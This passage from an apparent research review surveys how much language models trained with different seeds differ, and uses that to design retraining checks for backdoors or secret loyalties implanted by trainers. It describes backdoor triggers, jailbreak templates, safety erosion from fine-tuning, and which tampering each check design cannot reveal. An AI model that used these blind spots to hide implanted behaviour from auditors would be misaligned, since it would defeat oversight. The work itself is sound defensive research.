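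Question format can also change the spread between seeds. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the models scored at about chance when they had to name the letter of the right option, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.57 points. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the average score rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points.

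Madaan and colleagues recommend using probabilities more generally, in place of counts of right answers. They divide the average result by the standard deviation between seeds and get a much higher ratio for probabilities, for example 382 instead of 46 on ARC-Challenge. Most of that advantage comes from including the chance score in the average, since a model that knows nothing already gives the right answer a probability of about 25% on a test with four options. Counting only the result above chance, the ratio for ARC-Challenge is about 26 for probabilities and 17 for right answers. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives about 230 for probabilities and 390 for right answers. Probabilities contain more detail than a single chosen answer, but these figures do not show that they always separate models better.

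Results from a smaller model were slightly less reassuring. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a Llama-type model of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. The seed changed both the data order and the starting weights in some runs, and only the starting weights in others. Benchmark accuracy varied by 2 to 4 percentage points. If this is the gap between the best and worst runs, the standard deviation is about 0.7 to 1.4 points, because the gap among eight runs averages a little under three standard deviations. That is similar to the 7-billion-parameter results for the shorter tests. Allen-Zhu concluded that comparisons between model designs at this scale are often unreliable, since many published improvements are only about 2 points.

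Both sets of models were weak. The 7-billion-parameter models solved only 4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much seeds matter for abilities that appear with more training. However, Madaan and colleagues found that the spread stayed roughly constant as scores improved on three benchmarks, so there is some reason to expect similar figures for longer runs.

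### Measuring disagreement with KL divergence

Two models can choose the same answer with very different confidence. KL divergence captures this by comparing all the probabilities that the models give to the next token. Given the same preceding text, if one model gives token *x* the probability P(x) and the other gives it Q(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is in bits. If P generated the text, this is the average evidence each token provides that P wrote it and not Q.

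Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no". P gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, while Q gives them 50% each. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. Reversing the two models gives 0.32 bits, so a tester has to state which model comes first or average the two directions. KL(P‖Q) grows without bound as Q's probability for a token that P often produces approaches zero.

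Averaging equally good models can show that they disagree. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained several models on the same 200 million tokens with different seeds and averaged their raw outputs. The combination predicted new text better than a single model. An average of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the paper's estimate for one infinitely large model. Averaging would have changed nothing if the runs had learned identical predictions.

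With this kind of averaging, the reduction in loss (average prediction error) exactly equals the average KL divergence from the combined model to its members. In the paper's fitted curves, the loss is about 3.60 for one 300-million-parameter model and 3.34 for an unlimited number combined. The difference is 0.26 nats, or nearly 0.4 bits, per token. This setting probably exaggerates the disagreement between models, because they made 16 passes through a very small dataset and had ample opportunity to fit its random quirks.

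Kim and colleagues also found that changing only the data order, or only the starting weights, gave most of the benefit of changing both, which agrees with Summers and Dinneen's image-classifier experiments. This suggests that the ten models of Madaan and colleagues, which shared a data order, differed nearly as much as fully independent runs would have.

### Four phases of training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used KL divergence to follow the Pythia models through training. For each of the five sizes, they compared every pair among five seeds on a sample of 4,662 tokens and averaged the results. They found four phases:

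1. Until about step 16, the models give almost equal probability to every token, so they differ little.
2. From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike. All of them are learning how common each token is, and they mostly ignore the preceding text.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they move sharply apart as they start to use the preceding text, each in its own way.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more similar again. This phase begins at about the time the models learn to pick up patterns from earlier in the same text.

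The models' predictions improve throughout, including in the third phase, so two runs can both get better at predicting real text while their predictions move further apart. Model size affects the last phase most. Larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest barely reconverge and finish about as far apart as they started. The 410-million-parameter result may understate the benefit of size, because the five seeds include seed 3, one of the two runs that had gone wrong.

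Divergence between the trained models varies widely by token. The models converge well on common tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of". They diverge more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they disagree more than they did before training began. For example, the word ending "ied" had a divergence of 0.04, typical tokens about 0.41, and the capitalised fragment "LEY" 2.87. Word type is correlated with frequency, because function words tend to be common and rare tokens tend to be nouns, but a regression that included both supported the same conclusions.

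Names follow this pattern too. In the largest model, proper nouns diverged about as much as other nouns, and for every type of noun, the runs disagreed at least as much at the end of training as at the start. A tester who studies how a model completes sentences about a little-known politician would therefore be using the kind of text on which honest runs agree least. Adding many ordinary sentences to the sample would lower the average divergence but would not make the models agree more about the politician.

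The researchers found a similar progression on a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. The BERT copies also went through the last two phases, though their earliest saved checkpoints came too late to show the first two. The text was all in English and the sample was small, so the exact values for particular kinds of word are less certain than the overall pattern.

### A scale for the differences

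A divergence between seeds is easier to interpret alongside the divergences that other changes produce. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide this comparison in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They calculated the log-probability that each model gives to 10,000 passages averaging 972 bytes, where a byte is roughly one English character. Their method counts two models as close if these values differ by the same amount on every passage, and as far apart if the difference varies widely from passage to passage. They adjust the log-probabilities for each model's average and each passage's average, then estimate the divergence as half the mean squared difference that remains. Dividing by the passage length gives bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens.

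| What differs between the two models | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in a run | 0.01–0.05 |
| 1,000 training steps, early in a run (after the initial warm-up) | 0.05–0.1 |
| Seed, at 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Model size, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
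| Before and after rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.49 (median) |
| Random pairs from the same model family | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs from any family | 2.2 (median) |

The researchers estimate that the text itself carries about 0.71 bits of information per byte. The difference between seeds is about a seventh of that and a quarter of the typical change from fine-tuning, so independently pretrained copies are similar by this measure.

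The figure of 0.1 covers only seven well-behaved runs, because Kishino and colleagues left out seeds 3 and 4. It also comes from a single model size, whereas the fine-tuning and rounding figures come from dozens of popular models of various kinds. The ratios between these figures are therefore only a rough guide. The method infers the divergence from whole passages instead of comparing predictions token by token, so it takes little compute but is approximate.

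Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. On this scale, rounding moves a model about four times as far as pretraining it again with a new seed. Rounding also moves related models in nearly the same direction, so averaging over more passages would not remove the effect. The deployed model and the reproductions should therefore run at the same numerical precision, or the comparison may mostly measure the rounding.

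A team without money for several reproductions cannot estimate the spread from successive checkpoints of one run instead, because a single run stays in a small region of possible behaviour and other seeds end up in different regions. Late checkpoints typically lie only 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte apart, less than separate seeds do. Waiting longer between checkpoints helps little. In the last part of training, the squared distance of the weights from any starting point grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the squared distance between predictions grows only as about the fifth root of that number.

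### Whether larger models agree more

From 14 million to 410 million parameters, the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds become more similar as the models grow. This trend may continue in larger models for predictions that the training text can settle, because the better models fit that text, the less they can differ from each other. The argument is much weaker for rare names and unusual requests, since even a huge collection of text may contain very little about them.

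Other measures do not show the same improvement with size. Agreement on individual answers stayed at about 0.5 for the Pythia models, and both failed runs occurred at the largest of the five sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the published evidence consists of benchmark scores. When the PolyPythias appeared, Madaan and colleagues had not released their models, so outsiders could not calculate how often the ten runs gave the same answer or how much their probabilities differed.

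If a model of about that size has no implanted loyalty, a tester can expect its average scores on large benchmarks to fall within a point or two of the reproductions' average. No comparable figure exists for individual answers or for text about rarely mentioned people. These matter more in a search for a secret loyalty, and in the smaller models they vary much more than average scores do. None of these studies repeated pretraining for a model with more than 7 billion parameters. For a larger deployed model, the independent team would have to measure the spread with its own reproductions and pay the full cost of each run.

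## How much fine-tuning and safety training add to the differences

The pretraining studies mostly compared base models, but companies deploy assistants, and the post-training that produces an assistant has its own random seed. Post-training could increase the differences between runs by adding randomness, or reduce them by teaching every model the same behaviour. Experiments on small models suggest that, for refusals at least, post-training adds little randomness but preserves most of the differences from pretraining.

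### Fine-tuning BERT hundreds of times

To use BERT for a task such as judging film reviews, researchers add a small output layer with random starting weights, then fine-tune the whole network on examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this 2,100 times with the 340-million-parameter version, always from the same pretrained weights. One seed determined the starting weights of the new layer, which makes up 0.0006% of the model, and a second determined the order of the examples. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on each of three small datasets, and every combination of 15 seeds of each kind on a larger one.

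| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation, all runs | Only the order varies | Only the new layer varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Decide whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 2,500 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Spot ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) | 8,600 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Judge whether a film review is positive (SST) | 67,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

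A perfect score on each task is 1, so 0.061 is about six percentage points. Fixing either seed barely reduced the spread. Similarly, Summers and Dinneen found that any single source of randomness produced nearly the full variation in image classifiers. On the largest dataset the spread was more than 20 times smaller. Part of the variation on the three small datasets came from failed runs, which did no better than always giving the most common answer.

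Even when every run succeeds on the ordinary test, the models can differ sharply elsewhere. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes fine-tuning BERT 100 times on MNLI, again changing only the new layer and the order of the examples. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the test examples.

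They then tested the models on HANS, the collection of misleading sentence pairs that Sellam and colleagues later used with their 25 BERT copies. In one kind of pair, a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, so most of the stress tests did not reveal the problem, and neither did the ordinary test.

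*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The models that handled the misleading pairs fairly well and those that failed on them lay in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. All 100 had started from identical pretrained weights, so reproductions that share the deployed model's base model could still split into groups that behave differently on unusual inputs.

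### Which instability is avoidable

Researchers had blamed the instability on small datasets and on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities while learning a new task. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*.

To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, the spread returned almost to its original level, so the extra failures came from too few training steps rather than too few examples. Forgetting did occur in the failed runs, but those models had not learned the new task either, so the forgetting looked more like a symptom than a cause.

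In the failed runs, the gradients, which determine how far each weight moves at each step, almost vanished in the lower layers, so those layers hardly changed. The standard method for fine-tuning BERT lacked a correction that keeps the steps small at the start of training. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 passes over the training data. Across 25 seeds, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points on RTE, from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC and from 25.6 to 1.8 on CoLA.

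The remaining variation came from models that fitted the training examples equally well but differed on new ones. Better training settings do not remove this underspecification, but the settings still affect how sensitive a retraining check can be, because failed runs widen the spread.

Model size also affects how much fine-tuned copies differ. Jordan fine-tuned both versions of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. After he removed the part due to luck on particular test questions, 0.21 and 2.08 points remained. Mosbach and colleagues also found the smaller version stable.

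Much larger models can still be unstable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration with three seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring model did much worse on logic and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. But all three reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words.

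So the behaviour that the training directly taught was the same in every run, but accuracy varied. Three runs are too few to measure that variation well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

### Comparing the two seeds in BERT

None of these experiments varied the pretraining run. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) varied both the pretraining run and the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained ten BERT models at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task. On MNLI, two models from the same pretraining run but with different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 7.2% to 8.6% of the questions, depending on size, compared with 10.1% to 10.7% for two models from different pretraining runs. Most of the disagreement was therefore present even when the models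 shared a pretraining run.

The researchers also divided the variance between pretraining and fine-tuning. For a given question, *p* is the share of a pretraining run's fine-tuned copies that answer correctly. The variance due to fine-tuning is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pretraining runs, and the variance due to pretraining is the variance of *p* across those runs.

Suppose 90% of the copies of one pretraining run answer correctly, and 70% of the copies of another do. Fine-tuning contributes (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15. Pretraining contributes 0.1² = 0.01, because each run's rate is 0.1 away from the average of 0.8. Fine-tuning can therefore contribute much more by this measure even when the pretraining runs clearly differ.

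Averaged over all the MNLI questions, fine-tuning contributed 0.036 and pretraining 0.017 for the smallest models. For the largest, fine-tuning contributed 0.043 and pretraining 0.007. Across all three tasks, fine-tuning contributed two to eight times as much as pretraining, and the ratio was higher for larger models. One would therefore expect post-training to cause most of the differences between two assistants.

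### 150 models with the same safety training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, found the opposite for refusals. Of the published experiments, it comes closest to testing a set of honest reproductions of a safety-trained assistant.

The researchers mainly used the one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained language models in several sizes. The collection covers 25 pretraining recipes that differ only in their data, such as its source or filtering, and at this size it includes three runs of each recipe with different seeds. The researchers put all 75 base models through the same post-training with two different seeds, which gave 150 models. Post-training began with example conversations, including safety data, and continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which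 shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

Each model then answered each of 3,212 harmful requests 20 times. The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the researchers calculated the share of non-refusals for each prompt. These 3,212 rates make up the model's profile. The correlation between two profiles is 1 if their rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if the rates are unrelated. It ignores the overall level, so two models would still have a correlation of 1 if one model's rates were exactly ten percentage points higher on every prompt.

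### Correcting a correlation for sampling noise

A language model usually picks its words at random according to its probabilities, so 20 answers give only a rough estimate of how often it refuses. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The measured correlation between the refusal rates of even two identical models would therefore be below 1.

Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

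corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ · ρᵦ)

Here r is the measured correlation between models *a* and *b*, and each ρ is the reliability of one model's profile, meaning the expected correlation between two separate measurements of the same model. Independent noise adds to each profile's variance but not to their covariance, so it shrinks the true correlation by a factor of √(ρₐ · ρᵦ). Dividing r by that factor corrects for this.

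To estimate reliability, the researchers split each model's 20 answers into two sets of ten and calculated the correlation *h* between the two half-profiles. A profile based on 20 answers is more reliable than one based on ten, so they converted *h* to the reliability of the full profile, ρ = 2h/(1 + h). If *h* is 0.90, for example, ρ is about 0.95.

Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.953 across twelve models from one recipe. The measured correlation averaged 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing these averages by a typical reliability of 0.945 gives about 0.98 and 0.81.

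The correction helps any retraining check that samples answers, because it separates real differences between models from noise that more samples would remove. It does not remove the classifier's consistent mistakes, which recur in both halves of the answers and so count as real behaviour.

### What the correlations showed

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, but not the post-training seed | 0.984 |
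| The same recipe and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, but not the pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

The 0.844 in the table comes from a single recipe, while the other figures are averages over all 25. For that recipe alone, the first and third rows would be 0.985 and 0.814.

Changing the post-training seed had almost no effect on which requests a model refused, but changing the pretraining run had a large effect in all 25 recipes. The researchers found the same gap in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when they replaced the safety data with other public data.

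The figure of 0.811 overstates how alike separate runs are in some respects, because nearly all models refuse the most obvious requests, which raises every correlation. For a subset of prompts, the researchers could use each prompt's components to estimate its difficulty for a given model, then subtract that estimate. The gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

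When the pretraining runs already differed, changing the data as well lowered the correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779. A team that compared a deployed model with independently pretrained reproductions in this way would therefore learn little about whether the original trainers had used the documented pretraining data. However, the DataDecide recipes are ordinary text collections, and none contains data chosen to change how a model treats a particular person.

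The average refusal rate depended more on the recipe. The recipe explained 49% of the variance in how often models complied, the pretraining run within a recipe 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. One model per recipe was still not enough for a good comparison. When the researchers ranked two recipes using one model from each, the order was the opposite of the one from six-model averages 23.4% of the time. As an estimate of a recipe's average, a single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, compared with 1.99 points for the average of three base models with one post-training seed each.

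### Repeating a run from its own seed

If the seed determined the result, the original trainers could publish the seed and the independent team could recreate their model. To test whether it does, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. Only the hardware, the software versions and the order of the processors' arithmetic could differ. They gave the original and both reruns the same safety training.

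The original run and its two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for a shared run. Using identical hardware and software raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.839 and 0.842 between each rerun and the original to 0.851 between the two reruns. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed were slightly less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851), so the small advantage of sharing a seed does not hold for all prompts.

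In a separate test of identically seeded runs, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed. This extends Summers and Dinneen's result to full pretraining runs of a language model.

The researchers also trained two models that each combined the starting weights of one original run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between those that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between those that shared neither, so documenting either one alone would not have helped anyone recreate the behaviour.

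Post-training was far more repeatable. The team post-trained twelve of the models again from the same base models and with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among processors. The corrected correlation between old and new versions was 0.9999, and refusal rates moved by at most 2.2 points on any source of prompts. The weights differed only about a quarter as much as when the post-training seed was changed. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small disturbances matter much less after the earliest part of training.

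Post-training also took much less computing time, at about 30 processor-hours per model on Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with about 745 for one pretraining run. Whether the reproductions should share the deployed model's base model is therefore a major design choice.

### Recognising a pretraining run by its refusals

The profiles were distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. The researchers used the 75 models with one post-training seed as references, one per pretraining run, and matched each model with the other seed to the reference whose profile had the highest correlation with its own. With nearly all the prompts, they identified the right run for all 75 models. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were right 98% of the time on average.

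They used the same method to identify each model's recipe, classifying models from one of the recipe's three pretraining runs with references from the other two. This worked for 24 of 50 models, whereas guessing would get two right. The data therefore leave a trace in the model, but a much weaker one than the pretraining run does.

An auditor could use such a profile to check whether a deployed model was built on the base model the company named. A poor match would suggest that it was built on a different one. But the researchers only tested models that had been through the same post-training with a new seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much different fine-tuning would change the profile. A good match also would not be evidence against a loyalty added during post-training, because the base model would still be the one the company named.

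### How far the result can be trusted

All the models came from one family, had at most a billion parameters and went through versions of one post-training process. That process did not include reinforcement learning, which developers of current assistants rely on heavily, so the study gives no estimate of how much randomness reinforcement learning adds. Differences between copies could also be larger or smaller in bigger models.

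The classifier was another weakness. It labeled 52.8% of the answers as non-refusals, but after an audit with human labels the researchers estimated the true figure at 27.8%. Two models that share a pretraining run tend to give similar answers, so the classifier may make the same mistakes on both and exaggerate their similarity.

To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. By their labels, the correlation between models that shared a pretraining run was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs, before any correction for noise. The 95% interval is 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap appears to be real but its size is uncertain. The classifier gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers.

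### Why the BERT result and the refusal result can both hold

In both experiments, a new pretraining run made models differ more than a new fine-tuning seed alone, but the fine-tuning seed had a much larger effect on the BERT models than on refusals. Zhong and colleagues' figures imply that, for the largest BERT models, the correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers is about 0.68 within a pretraining run and 0.63 between runs. For refusals, the corresponding correlations are 0.984 and 0.811.

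One reason is that fine-tuning BERT involves more randomness. It adds a new layer with random weights and randomly switches off parts of the network during training, while the safety training did neither. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dodge and colleagues found almost as much variation when they changed only the order of the examples.

The measurements differ too. A BERT classifier gives one fixed label per question, so a drop in its confidence in the right answer from 51% to 49% counts as a complete disagreement. The refusal study estimated a rate from 20 answers, and a change in that rate from 51% to 49% would barely affect the correlation. Small shifts caused by the fine-tuning seed therefore affect the BERT results much more.

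The behaviour being tested probably matters too. The MNLI questions resembled the fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning largely determined the answers, and the models disagreed on borderline cases. The harmful requests were more unusual, and the safety data may not have determined how to respond to them. A model's response would then depend on what it had learned in pretraining. Similarly, the pretraining seed mattered more for the MultiBERTs on misleading sentence pairs than on ordinary questions.

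Neither experiment separates these explanations, but the refusal study is probably the better guide for someone testing for a loyalty, who would also sample many free-form answers on subjects that post-training covers only lightly. Chang and colleagues cite research that found language models' cognitive biases also follow the base model more than the instruction data.

### Models that match after one stage and separate in the next

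Two models can behave alike at an intermediate checkpoint and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as general web text, mathematics or text about safety. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by the same DPO.

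After supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. During DPO, which rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points for the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points for the copy trained on safety text. These figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations below one point.

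Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the researchers trained the same two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and by 6.1 points in the safety-text copy.

In another test, two copies read the same web text and the same safety text in opposite orders. On one benchmark, refusals fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 when it came first. The copies in these experiments differed in their data, not just their seeds, so the results do not measure ordinary run-to-run spread. They show that a tester should compare finished models, because two models that match after supervised fine-tuning can have a difference that appears only after the next stage.

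The effect shrank as the extra text became a smaller part of pretraining. When the 500 million tokens made up about 1% of the earlier training, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal, averaged slightly differently from the figure above. At 0.1%, the benefit was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds. After four trillion tokens of earlier training, it was about 0.5 points. An undocumented change of that size would probably not show up in the refusal rates of a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. These experiments did not measure changes aimed at one narrow behaviour, which could have a different effect.

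### Fine-tuning a model that already has safety training

Many deployed models have been further fine-tuned for a particular use, which can weaken their safety training even when the examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models from Meta and Mistral on two sets of general questions and answers, neither of which contained safety-related questions. They fine-tuned each model on each set with five random seeds, then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe instructions.

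Every fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of the unsafe instructions than the model it started from, but the increase varied by seed. The variation was largest for Meta's one-billion-parameter model, which complied with 73% of the instructions after one run and 82% after another.

That range overstates the typical effect of the seed, because it was the largest range among many combinations and includes sampling noise. With 440 instructions and one answer to each, random word choice alone could produce a standard deviation of up to two points. A single fine-tuned model's score varied when the researchers tested it five times. Sampling several answers to each prompt, as the refusal study did, would separate this noise from the effect of the seed.

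Fraser and colleagues also had Meta's model write its own answers to the same questions and then fine-tuned it on those. Its compliance with unsafe instructions stayed far lower than after training on the human-written answers, so most of the loss of safety came from the new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes its model on harmless customer data and leaves that step out of the recipe, the deployed model may refuse far less often than any reproduction, even though nobody has implanted a loyalty.

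## Choosing what the reproduction shares with the original

An independent team can reuse the original's seed, base model or saved checkpoints instead of repeating the whole training run. Sharing more with the original tends to reduce the run-to-run spread, which makes a small departure from the recipe easier to notice. But the reproduction also inherits any tampering in the shared parts, and a comparison can't reveal tampering that both models contain.

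The table lists five designs, from most to least independent. None can reveal poison in the documented data, because all five train on that data. The correlations are the refusal results from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

| What the team repeats | What the reproduction shares, besides the recipe | Run-to-run spread that remains | Tampering it can't reveal |
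|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run, with a new seed | Nothing | Full (correlation 0.811) | None beyond poison in the documented data |
| The whole run, with the original seed on other hardware | Starting weights and data order | Nearly full (0.844) | A backdoor that depends on the starting weights or data order |
| Post-training only | The base model | Small (0.984) | Anything the trainers did in pretraining |
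| Short stretches of training | The checkpoint before each stretch | Very small if the stretches are short | Anything already in that checkpoint, or in stretches nobody repeats |
| Steps or stretches, bit for bit | The checkpoint, the data order and the exact arithmetic | None | Anything already in the checkpoint or in steps nobody repeats, and a backdoor that depends on the data order |

### Repeating the whole run

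A reproduction with a new seed throughout could in principle reveal undocumented data at any stage, a swapped model or a backdoor that depends on the data order. But the team then has to accept all the variation between training runs. The refusal study measured this variation with jailbreak templates, which are standard texts wrapped around a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. When one template succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on one model, their order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run of the same recipe, but only 2.2% of the time on a model from the same pretraining run. A tester who finds that the deployed model favors one politician over another by a similar margin may therefore find that some honestly made reproductions favor the other politician.

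Even this design usually shares some software with the original. Jia and colleagues note that attackers can also hide backdoors in a model's architecture or in the software and hardware that train it, which their own method does not cover. A team that uses the same libraries as the original trainers would inherit any backdoor in them. It can reduce this risk by using different libraries and processors, much as Wheeler's method uses a second compiler.

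Reusing the original seed on other hardware is a poor compromise for pretraining, because it gives the reproduction the same starting weights and data order as the original but barely reduces the spread between runs.

The seed may matter more in other kinds of training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that changing the type of processor had far less effect than changing the data order. The distance between two models' weights averaged 1.1 when only the processor differed and 133.2 when the data order differed, and the distance between their outputs averaged 0.26 and 5.3. It is unclear from the paper which of its two test models these figures describe. The result may not conflict with the pretraining experiments, because one of the test models was a fine-tuned language model and small disturbances matter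 much less after the earliest part of training.

### Sharing the base model

If the reproductions start from the company's own base model and repeat only post-training, most of the spread in refusals disappears. Repeating post-training also takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, so a team could run many more reproductions. This design suits a search for tampering with post-training data.

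A reproduction that starts from the original's base model can't reveal anything about pretraining. If the original trainers implanted a loyalty by putting undocumented text into the pretraining data, every reproduction starts with that loyalty in its weights. The deployed model and the reproductions could then match closely even though all of them contain the loyalty. The company supplying the base model also has to show that it came from the documented pretraining.

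A compromise is to start from an earlier checkpoint, say a tenth of the way through pretraining, and repeat everything after it. The team would then inherit only what the trainers did in that first tenth. It is unclear how much this would reduce the spread, because Kwok and colleagues got different results from Summers and Dinneen on how much randomness matters after the start of training.

### Repeating short stretches

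The team can go further and repeat only short stretches of the original run, starting each from the original run's preceding checkpoint. Honest copies then stay close together because they start from identical weights and have few steps to drift apart. If a stretch is a single step on the same batch of data, they differ only by rounding. A backdoor requires the model to learn a second task in the same stretch, so it should push the weights somewhere that ordinary training would not.

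The best evidence that this works comes from Jia and colleagues, who studied how a customer could check untrusted cloud providers for backdoors. In their main experiments, they simulated eight honest and eight malicious providers, each with its own machine and seed. The providers trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or photographs of traffic signs. Each malicious provider used a different backdoor. One put a small white square in the corner of an image, and another warped the whole image too slightly for people to notice. The researchers tuned the backdoors to preserve ordinary accuracy, even if this made the backdoors weak.

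Halfway through training, all 16 providers received the same checkpoint and trained it for about five more passes through the data, or 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The customer then looked for outliers:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of returned models. Sixteen models give 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 distances.
2. Find the honest cluster. Eight honest models should produce 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 distances of similar size. The customer sorts all 120 distances and picks the 28 neighbouring values with the smallest variance.
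3. Test each provider against the cluster. An honest provider's model should lie at a typical honest distance from the seven other honest models. The customer looks for seven neighbouring values among the provider's 15 distances that could plausibly belong to the cluster, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how two sets of numbers are distributed. If every such group fails at the 0.01 significance level, the customer rejects the provider.

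Jia and colleagues mainly measured the distance between models with a method called Zest. It hides different parts of each reference image, records how the model's answers change, and summarises the pattern for that image with a simple linear model. Two models are close if their summaries are similar. Comparing the weights directly also separated honest from malicious providers under normal conditions, but an attacker who knew about that measure could defeat it. None of the simulated attackers could defeat Zest, even when they knew which reference images it would use.

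The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times with different datasets and settings. The method caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly accused one honest provider, so 239 of its 240 verdicts on individual providers (99.6%) were correct. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified. A stricter significance level of 0.001 would have avoided the false alarm, but the researchers suggested it after seeing the result.

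Two further tests support the explanation that the method works only when honest runs differ little from one another. At the start of training, when honest runs diverge fastest, accuracy fell to 74%. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, tenfold also spread the honest models too widely for the method to identify their cluster reliably. Lengthening the stretch of training from 400 to 4,000 steps made little difference.

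In some of the experiments, the shared checkpoint already contained a backdoor. The method correctly cleared the honest providers, since they had done nothing wrong during the stretch of training being checked. A retraining check would likewise miss a loyalty from an earlier stage unless the team also repeated the training that introduced it.

### Coverage and cost

Repeating only some of the stretches saves money but can miss the tampering. Suppose the original run has *T* steps, each stretch has *k* steps, and the customer repeats *m* randomly chosen stretches at a total of *n* providers, including the original one. Then

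chance that a particular step falls in a repeated stretch = *m* · *k* / *T*

extra training steps = *m* · *k* · (*n* − 1)

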